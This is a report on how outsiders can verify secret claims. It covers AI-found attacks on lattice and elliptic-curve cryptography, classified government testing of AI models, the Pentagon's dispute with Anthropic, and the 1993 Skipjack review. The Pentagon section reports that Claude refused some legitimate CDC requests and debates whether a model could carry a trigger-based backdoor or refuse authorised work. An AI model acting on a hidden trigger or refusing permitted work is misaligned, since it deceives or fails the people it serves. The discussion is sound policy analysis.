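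In an invented example of the effect, the old method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes n^(10 × log₂ n).

| Size (n) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2²⁵⁶⁰ |

The new method is much slower than the old one at size 256, about 17 million times faster at 1,024 and vastly faster at 65,536. But nobody could ever carry out either method at any of these sizes. The result is a major theoretical advance that doesn't change the security of data protected with a key of size 256.

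ML-KEM and ML-DSA are in a similar position. Both standards build their lattices from blocks of size 256, and the stronger versions use more blocks of the same size. As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the new attack gains its advantage as the blocks get larger, but the block size in these standards is fixed. Adding blocks makes the attack even slower, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

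CIRG also estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the weakest versions, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. That number has 302 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. ML-KEM-512 is meant to be roughly as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, which an attacker could find in about 2¹²⁸ guesses. The older attacks are therefore also infeasible, but they need far fewer operations than the new one.

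### What the proofs settled and what they left to judgement

Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This settled whether the theorems were true, which might otherwise have taken referees months, so CIRG's members could work on other questions.

Lean cannot show what a theorem means for security. People have to judge whether the problem in the theorem is close enough to the one that protects real messages. They also have to estimate how many operations the attack would need at real sizes, which an asymptotic theorem doesn't give. CIRG's members used AI models to help improve the attack and make this estimate. They published the estimate in a footnote without the calculation, but outsiders have the papers and can make their own. Ryan independently judged that the attack doesn't affect the standards at their present sizes,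 and Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, said the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists.

It is much harder to predict whether someone will improve the attack. CIRG thinks improvements are likely in the near future but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic says it tried to extend the method to widely used systems and failed, but it still lost some long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and are slightly faster than earlier ones. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are.

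The experts agreed on the mathematics but gave somewhat different advice. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that depend on different kinds of mathematics. Ryan told people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a bigger risk than the attack. Both positions are sensible, since CIRG was mostly advising people who are still choosing a system, for whom the stronger settings have few drawbacks.

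### How independent the review was

CIRG's members, most of them academics, serve in a personal capacity, and CIRG lists their employers only for identification. The group is also much less dependent on Anthropic than METR was on OpenAI, because its members could read the evidence without the company's permission once the papers were out.

The group was not entirely separate from Anthropic either. "Several" members received the findings two weeks early, but the assessment does not name them or give the conditions they accepted. The group's website appeared only a day before its verdict, and an Anthropic employee was the first to draw wide attention to it. Members who had the papers for two weeks presumably did much of the analysis, and the others had less time to disagree.

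Some members also had a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and others built much of the theory behind structured lattices. Justin Thaler and Chris Peikert have ties to cryptocurrency businesses. Experts without such ties would be hard to find, since the people best qualified to assess an attack on lattices have spent their careers on them. Any bias from these interests would probably have been towards reassurance. But CIRG also urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on other designs, which one would not expect from people protecting their own work.

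None of this matters much for the main result, because a cryptographer who suspects CIRG of overstating ML-KEM's security can read the same papers and publish a lower estimate of the computation needed to break it.

CIRG's independence cannot make up for what Anthropic left unpublished. The company said it found no better non-quantum attack on mainstream lattice systems and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Peikert had made a similar request in an article on 20 November and also wanted academics to have access to the strongest models and enough computing time to use them.

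NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, but it published no analysis. NIST chose these standards, so its confidence adds little to CIRG's public reasoning. It also announced that it would retire older encryption sooner than planned, though Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that the agency gave no new dates.

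### The warnings of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate the transition to post-quantum cryptography". It said discoveries disclosed by AI companies, together with existing worries about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) quotes both passages.

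That day, the NSA also published a calmer joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They reached this view in consultation with the companies.

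The two documents have different readers. An intelligence agency may need to keep a message secret for thirty years, so it has to worry now about an attack that will become practical in ten. An online shop can tolerate more risk. The words "immediate and widespread" also don't rule out a threat that is distant, or one that is immediate for a few valuable targets. The NSA had another reason for urgency, because its rules would require new national security systems to support post-quantum methods from 1 January.

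Neither document named a company, an algorithm or a type of attack. At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice standards. According to thezvi, the warnings came from unpublished discoveries by both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers.

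Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not change its migration guidance after the lattice papers, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, later said the American warning strengthened the case for organisations with sensitive data to migrate faster, but also recommended a measured approach.

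OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others endorsed the US government's guidance on 2 December. Their endorsement shows that they did not object to the advice, but it is weaker evidence that the discoveries are serious, because a company can support better encryption whatever prompted the recommendation.

### What outsiders can work out

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed discoveries |
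|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic, using an internal Claude model | AI companies that the agencies did not name |
| Affected systems | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory only | Some encryption in use |
| Early access | Several cryptographers and the US government | The government and at least one other company, Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can check | The proofs and the cost estimates | The wording of official advice, and what informed companies do |
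| What they cannot check | Anthropic's failed attempts | Whether the discoveries are correct, how practical they are and what they affect |

The NSA's technical guidance has attracted the most scrutiny. It told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, inferred from the list that the secret discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian collects this and other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken P-256, the most widely used of these curves. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256.

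Together these clues make P-256 the best guess, but each has another explanation. None of the methods on the NSA's list was already approved for national security systems, so the agency may only have been repeating its rules. Google and Mozilla may have private information, or they may just have read Valsorda, and Schneier's source is anonymous.

RSA looks less likely to be affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, so it probably doesn't expect RSA of that size to fail soon. Prince soon backed down and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

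Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. An attacker should need about 2¹²⁸ steps to break P-256. If someone found a way to do it in 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a million machines each performing a trillion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. Such an attack would fit everything officials have said, because it would affect the security of encryption in use, justify replacing the curve and pose no immediate threat. An attack that a rich government could carry out against a handful of targets next year would also fit their statements, and outsiders cannot tell which kind they face.

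Several experts have urged calm, saying there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). This is true of the public evidence, but that is not very reassuring because the agencies have kept the relevant evidence secret. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, and described the change as a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

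If the attack is practical, the companies could demonstrate it without revealing how it works. Outsiders would generate a public key, and a company would return the matching private key. If the attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the companies couldn't run this test at full size, but they might still be able to run it on a much smaller curve.

### Whether to keep the details secret

The case for withholding the method is strong. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw with one update, but organisations need years to replace an encryption algorithm, and some old devices can't change at all. Criminals and foreign governments could use a published attack throughout that time. Anyone who had recorded encrypted messages could also use it on them, and a later upgrade wouldn't protect those copies.

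Naming the algorithm also carries some risk, because other people with powerful AI models would learn where to look, and a problem can be much easier to solve once people know that a solution exists.

Soghoian argues that the secrecy is itself harmful. Without solid information people panic, and a rushed migration can take important systems offline. Organisations also need to know what to replace first. A hospital that uses both P-256 and RSA should start with P-256 if it is weak and RSA is sound for now, but the official statements do not include this advice. Academic cryptographers could normally help, but Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

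Soghoian's other objection concerns the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. If the agency knew about these weaknesses and kept them secret in order to use them, industry lost years in which it could have made the change cheaply. No public evidence shows that the NSA did this, but in 2014 Bloomberg reported that it had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied the report. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

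The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the method than for the algorithm's name. Attackers can read Valsorda's analysis too, and they need only a plausible target, whereas a hospital needs a reason to spend money. Officials could also publish a rough estimate of severity, or a date by which they will release the details, with even less risk. Anthropic's two-week delay before releasing the lattice papers would be far too short for encryption that billions of people use, but if the delay is open-ended, nobody outside the government and the companies can judge whether the secrecy is still necessary.

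Congress may learn more from a classified briefing. Hours before Anthropic released the lattice papers, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange one with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. They wanted to know whether advanced AI could break encryption and what agencies needed to protect their networks. The request came before the 2 December announcement, which may be why it did not include the NSA.

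Lawmakers could ask useful questions about cost and timing, but few could judge whether an attack on an elliptic curve is sound. The government would have to clear outside cryptographers to judge that and let them publish a conclusion, as it did with the secret Skipjack cipher in 1993.

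## Secret government model testing and its review by Congress and the courts

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that makes secret testing a regular part of US AI policy. Security agencies design the tests and decide which models count as dangerous. Anyone who doubts a result has to go through Congress, public-records law or the courts. The clearest examples of what courts can do are Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's claim that the company might tamper with its own models. Judges in the two cases reached opposite results within a month.

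### The executive order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision that belongs to the director of the NSA. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with their first "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The government's access period can therefore end well before the public release.

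The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. They must consult the director of NIST, which houses CAISI, but the order never mentions CAISI. The order also covers only hacking, although CAISI tests whether models can help with biological weapons too.

The order leaves it almost entirely to officials to decide what a company learns about its own result. They are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a full report or just a yes or no. The order does not require them to give reasons and provides no appeal, and its last section rules out using it as the basis for a lawsuit. It is more specific about protecting the secrets that companies hand over, with terms covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

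Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model on them, and a good hacking test may contain unpatched software vulnerabilities. These reasons don't justify hiding the threshold or the scoring method. A company that learns only that its model is covered can't tell how long the testers spent on it or whether a weaker public model would have met the same threshold. The order doesn't require any comparison with existing tools, so a model could count as covered even if it adds no capability beyond theirs.

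The order also disclaims any power to require licences for new models. This gave Anthropic little protection, since ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence for Fable 5. Officials complained at the time that the company had failed to honour the order. But Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and the framework wasn't due until 1 August, so there was no agreed procedure to follow yet.

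### The unpublished framework

The White House met its August deadline, according to an Axios report cited by MeriTalk. But as of early August, the administration had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The public therefore didn't know where the threshold was, how many attempts testers make, or what a developer could do if it thought the testers were wrong. Officials could publish all of these details without revealing any test questions.

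It is also unclear how voluntary the testing is in practice. Five senators wrote in August that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. No one has said that a law required this, but a company that had seen Fable 5 go offline in June might well treat a request as an order.

### Whether a government tester can be neutral

A government agency is not a neutral evaluator when the government made the disputed claim, and some agencies are less neutral than others. The NSA sets the threshold under the June order and reportedly lobbied for export controls before Fable 5 came out. It has also reportedly deployed Mythos, and an agency that uses a hacking model has its own reasons to want few others to have it.

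CAISI was the obvious counterweight because it is a civilian body with technical staff and used to publish its assessments. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the executive order, though it kept testing for internal use. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not explain why publication had to stop.

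By October the unit had become CAISSI, and the White House was planning to bring over three of the unit's senior officials. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the unit six months earlier.

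The Associated Press' November article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials as saying that the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement neither confirmed nor denied the new arrangement, and was about Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", a group under the Director of National Intelligence, and a study of AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

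Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring CAISSI prominence and money. Both could happen, and CAISSI needs the money. But in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the President had reportedly approved the restrictions, CAISSI's staff would report to people who had already taken a side. An informal arrangement also leaves less of a record of who asked for what.

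CAISI's researchers seem capable of independent judgement, since they reportedly praised Fable 5's safeguards while their own department was restricting the model. But testers who can't publish their results can't correct a company or cabinet secretary who misreports them.

### Questions from Congress and requests for records

In the August letter, the Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary".

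This format is sensible because officials have to put their reasoning in the public part unless they can justify classifying it, and senators who read the annex can say publicly whether it supports that reasoning. But officials still decide what goes into the annex. The senators were also asking about policy in general, so even a full answer might not have included the evidence against any particular model. As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply. They wanted Congress to write the testing process into law, partly because they feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without warning. Such a law could also require the kind of answer they were requesting.

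The nonprofit Protect Democracy has instead sued for government records. Such suits usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The Act exempts properly classified information, trade secrets and much internal advice, which probably cover most of what an evaluator would want. A judge can read the withheld documents privately, but only to decide whether the agency may withhold them, not to assess the quality of a test.

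Even so, a records suit can reveal useful facts about how officials reached a decision. In the Fable 5 dispute, it would help to know whether any CAISI assessment of the bypass existed before 12 June, even if the assessment itself remained secret.

### The Pentagon's claims about Claude

Courts can demand more from a government than a senator can by letter, because a government defending a decision in court normally has to give its reasons. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, in March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions on lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

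On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. One of them defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The label therefore implied that Anthropic was technically able to subvert the Pentagon's systems, which the company denied.

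According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo and had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei, so the Pentagon's technical assessment came from its own negotiator. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

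| Michael's claim | Anthropic's answer | The government's position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation | It cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery | Offered no evidence and stopped relying on the claim |
| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduces new data | A delivered model does not change, and any replacement needs the Pentagon's approval | Offered no evidence of drift |
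| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud companies test every model before use | Changes by the vendor could be hard to detect, but Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | Military decisions belong to the Pentagon | Anthropic had said in December that officials would have to call for permission to go beyond a limit |

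Judge Rita Lin had Michael's memo, two declarations he wrote after the lawsuit began, his emails with Amodei, and sworn statements from two Anthropic executives. One executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, but did not tell the court it had found any.

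Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She found that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Three days before the announcements, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

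The evidence that Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model is strong. The Pentagon controls its own systems, could check them for a connection to Anthropic, and had good reason to tell the court if it found one.

The evidence on hidden behaviour is weaker. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger might never set it off. Lin found that the government had offered nothing to show that the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a backdoor, but she did not find that Claude has none. Michael's underlying worry was reasonable, but it applies to every AI company that supplies the military, so it is a better argument for testing all their models thoroughly than for banning one of them.

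### The appeals court's different question

Challenges to the other designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, a three-judge panel upheld that designation two to one. In the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" and "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. He relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

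Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the judges considered different risks. Lin considered whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage the Pentagon's systems, while Katsas considered whether it might supply a model that refuses some of the work. Refusal is far more plausible, because AI companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

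The parties in Lin's court did not dispute that Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. That is compatible with Katsas's concern, since a company that can't control a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks.

A neutral evaluator with cleared staff could measure this by giving Claude Gov and rival models the same list of lawful military tasks and counting the refusals. The Pentagon had the models and was already testing them, but Lin's account of the evidence includes no such count. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, it had heard only praise from government customers for Claude's performance. A refusal rate would have been more informative than either the praise or Michael's memo.

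Judges also defer to the government on national security. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court can decide whether officials had reasonable grounds for a fear without deciding whether the fear is correct. Hegseth nevertheless responded to the September ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk".

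Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer had already told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer to the blacklisting, though with it Anthropic concedes that a military with doubts about a supplier may reasonably choose another.

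Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Lin's ruling against the other designation still stands, and the rest of the government may use Anthropic's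 products.

### Evidence that only a judge reads

American judges can read classified evidence privately, without showing it to the other side. Lin's case didn't test whether this is a good way to check a secret finding about an AI model, because the government filed its entire administrative record publicly. The government was less open at first. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that it received the written determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

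The case suggests what can go wrong when only a judge sees the evidence. If Michael's memo had been classified, Lin would have read a senior official's statement that Anthropic could switch Claude off mid-battle, and Anthropic could not have answered it point by point. She might have noticed that the memo didn't explain how, but most judges aren't engineers and would hesitate to overrule the Pentagon on a technical matter with no one to tell them it was wrong.

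Lin drew a partial remedy from earlier cases about organisations that the government had labelled as terrorist groups or Chinese military companies. Unless the matter is urgent, officials must notify the organisation before acting, disclose the unclassified material and allow a written reply. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, citing Anthropic's petition, that the D.C. Circuit majority, by contrast, thought it harmless that the Pentagon had skipped such steps, because they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

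That may well be true of Hegseth, who announced his decision before Michael had written the memo. But a company's reply is useful even if the official ignores it, because a court can later compare it with the official's claim. If the technical evidence is secret, a judge could also appoint an expert to read it. The government could still deny the expert a security clearance, but it would have to do so in front of the judge.

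### California's confidential reports

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers rather than the government test the models, and they report to the state. The largest developers have to publish their safety policies and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers generally have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's records law, though the office is to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

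*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while letting public bodies verify what they say.

So far the law promotes disclosure more than verification. It doesn't require outside testing, so a state official who reads that a model poses little risk has no independent result to compare with the claim. Ziosi and the other authors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They also think the state has yet to settle important details, such as how to prioritize incident reports.

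SB 53 would help most in a dispute where a state official doubted a company's account and could compare it with what the company had reported months earlier. Under the federal order, a company has no similar record of what the government believed about its model unless officials choose to share it. But California is now suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer that expects the state to use its confidential reports against it in court has reason to have lawyers write them and to include no more than the law requires.

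## Outside cryptographers' review of the classified Skipjack cipher in 1993

In April 1993 the US government offered the public an encryption chip but refused to reveal how its cipher worked. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, so the government let five outsiders study the secret design and publish their conclusions. It declassified the cipher in 1998, which let any cryptographer check their conclusions.

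### The Clipper chip and the objections to it

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,295 device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephone lines. Police and the FBI feared that criminals would use such devices to defeat wiretaps, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip*. The Clinton administration responded with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. After the government lobbied the company, AT&T put the chip in a new version of its device.

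The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, called Skipjack, and classified it as secret. Each call had its own key, and each chip had a permanent key, which the government split between two "escrow agents". At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its identity and an encrypted copy of the call's key. An official tapping the line could read the chip's identity, get the two parts of its permanent key from the agents, and use them to recover the call's key.

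In this dispute, the government vouched for the system's safety and companies doubted it. Critics suspected that Skipjack contained a "trap door", a deliberate weakness that would let agencies listen without asking the escrow agents for keys. NIST, the chip's official sponsor, denied this and said a trap door would be unnecessary because agencies could get the keys with a court order.

On the day of the announcement, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR, 1993) called on the government to publish the technical data. In June its Washington office pointed out that an agency that intercepts communications has a conflict of interest when it writes security standards. In *CPSR NIST Crypto Statement*, Rotenberg, Sobel and Banisar (1993) also quoted NIST's 1989 plan for a related set of standards, which required algorithms to be "public, unclassified". NIST's computer security advisory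 board wanted the government to delay Clipper until further study was complete, according to EPIC (1993).

### Who served on the panel

NIST invited 11 experts, and six declined. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reported that each expert had to obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly about the findings without revealing the cipher's detailed workings. The five who accepted met for three days in June and three in July at a classified laboratory in Maryland, and worked separately in between. They published their interim report on 28 July, just over five weeks after they started.

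| Member | Employer | Work between the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Brickell | Sandia National Laboratories | Specified a set of statistical tests |
| Dorothy Denning | Georgetown University | Refined and ran the tests at the NSA, and analysed the cipher's structure |
| Stephen Kent | BBN Communications | Compared Skipjack with ciphers that protect classified data |
| David Maher | AT&T | Developed a way of assessing risk |
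| Walter Tuchman | Amperif | Studied how well the chips resisted reverse engineering |

Not all of the reviewers were neutral. Maher was working on AT&T's use of the chip during the review, so his employer had a commercial interest in the result. Another reviewer came from Sandia, a government laboratory. Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, which made him better qualified to compare them with Skipjack but also less of an outsider.

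An unsigned message on the Interesting People mailing list questioned whether any of the reviewers was a cryptanalyst, a specialist in breaking ciphers. The worry was reasonable, since designing a cipher and attacking one take different skills. The NSA had also classified Skipjack as not releasable to foreign nationals. That ruled out Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israelis who had been the first to publish one of the most powerful methods of attack and would later come closest to breaking Skipjack.

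### What the panel tested itself

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review*, admitted that they could not match the scale of the NSA's evaluation of the cipher, because that would have taken many person-years. They mostly reviewed how the NSA had designed and evaluated it. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of people had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The team's head believed that attackers could do no better than try every key. The reviewers could not independently check how thorough this work had been.

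The panel also ran some tests of its own, with suggestions from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford. The tests ran on an NSA supercomputer, and NSA staff helped with the programming.

Most of the tests checked for patterns, because a strong cipher's output should look random. In one test, described in *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993), the panel encrypted 10,000 random messages with the same key, then checked whether all 256 combinations of eight chosen output bits appeared about equally often. It repeated this 10,000 times with different keys and bits, using a threshold that a random function would fail about 1% of the time. Skipjack failed 0.87% of the time. Seven similar tests checked for connections between the output and the message or key, with failure rates between 0.99% and 1.1%.

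Another test repeatedly used the cipher's output to choose the next key and counted the steps in the loop that eventually formed. With N possible keys, the average loop for a random function has √(πN/8) steps. Skipjack matched this closely for sets of up to 2⁴⁰ keys. For 2⁵⁶ keys, the panel had time for only one run, which produced a loop of 29 million steps, compared with an expected average of 168 million. A random function would produce a loop that short about one time in eight, so the result is not alarming. The full cipher has 2⁸⁰ keys, but the panel did not have time to test sets larger than 2⁵⁶.

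These results rule out crude faults, but a cipher with a cleverly designed trap door would probably pass every one of these tests. The panel's other checks bore more directly on how an attacker would work:

- Denning studied whether differential cryptanalysis would work. This method encrypts pairs of messages with known differences and looks for clues to the key in how the outputs differ. The panel concluded that it would be no faster than trying every key.
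- The panel looked for "weak keys", which make a cipher easier to break. It saw no symmetry in the design that would produce them, and tested two suspicious keys, one all zeros and the other all ones. Both were sound.
- DES, the government's existing encryption standard, has a symmetry that lets attackers halve the work of trying every key. The panel found that Skipjack does not.
- Members compared Skipjack's structure with that of NSA ciphers for classified data, with close help from the person who had designed Skipjack.

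The panel concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack, meaning one much faster than trying every key. That was a strong conclusion for a few weeks of part-time work, and it was reasonable only if the NSA's account of its own evaluation was honest and complete.

### The 36-year estimate

If there is no faster attack than trying every key, a cipher's strength depends on the length of its key. DES keys have 56 bits and Skipjack's have 80. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys, so trying all of Skipjack's takes 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as much work. The panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, 24 halvings would offset the extra work after 36 years, so breaking Skipjack in 2029 would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

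The arithmetic is correct, but the panel then concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack this way for 30 to 40 years. That follows only if nobody could break DES in 1993. The panel's evidence was that nobody had demonstrated a break, which is weak evidence about intelligence agencies because they have no reason to demonstrate one.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for $220,000 that could find a DES key in four and a half days on average. Schneier (1998), in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, pointed out that cryptographers had been accurately predicting the falling cost of such a machine since the late 1970s. By the panel's rule, the same machine would have cost a little over $2 million in 1993, which many governments could have afforded.

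The rule also gives a rough price for an equally fast machine that breaks Skipjack:

| Year | Cost if prices halve every 18 months |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $3.7 trillion |
| 2016 | $900 million |
| 2026 | $9 million |

These figures depend on the assumption about falling prices, and the machine would still need days for each key. But a rich intelligence agency might well have paid $900 million for it in 2016, only 23 years after the panel's report. The panel's estimate was sound for protection against ordinary criminals but too optimistic for protection against a major government. The panel would have avoided this problem by stating which attackers it had in mind.

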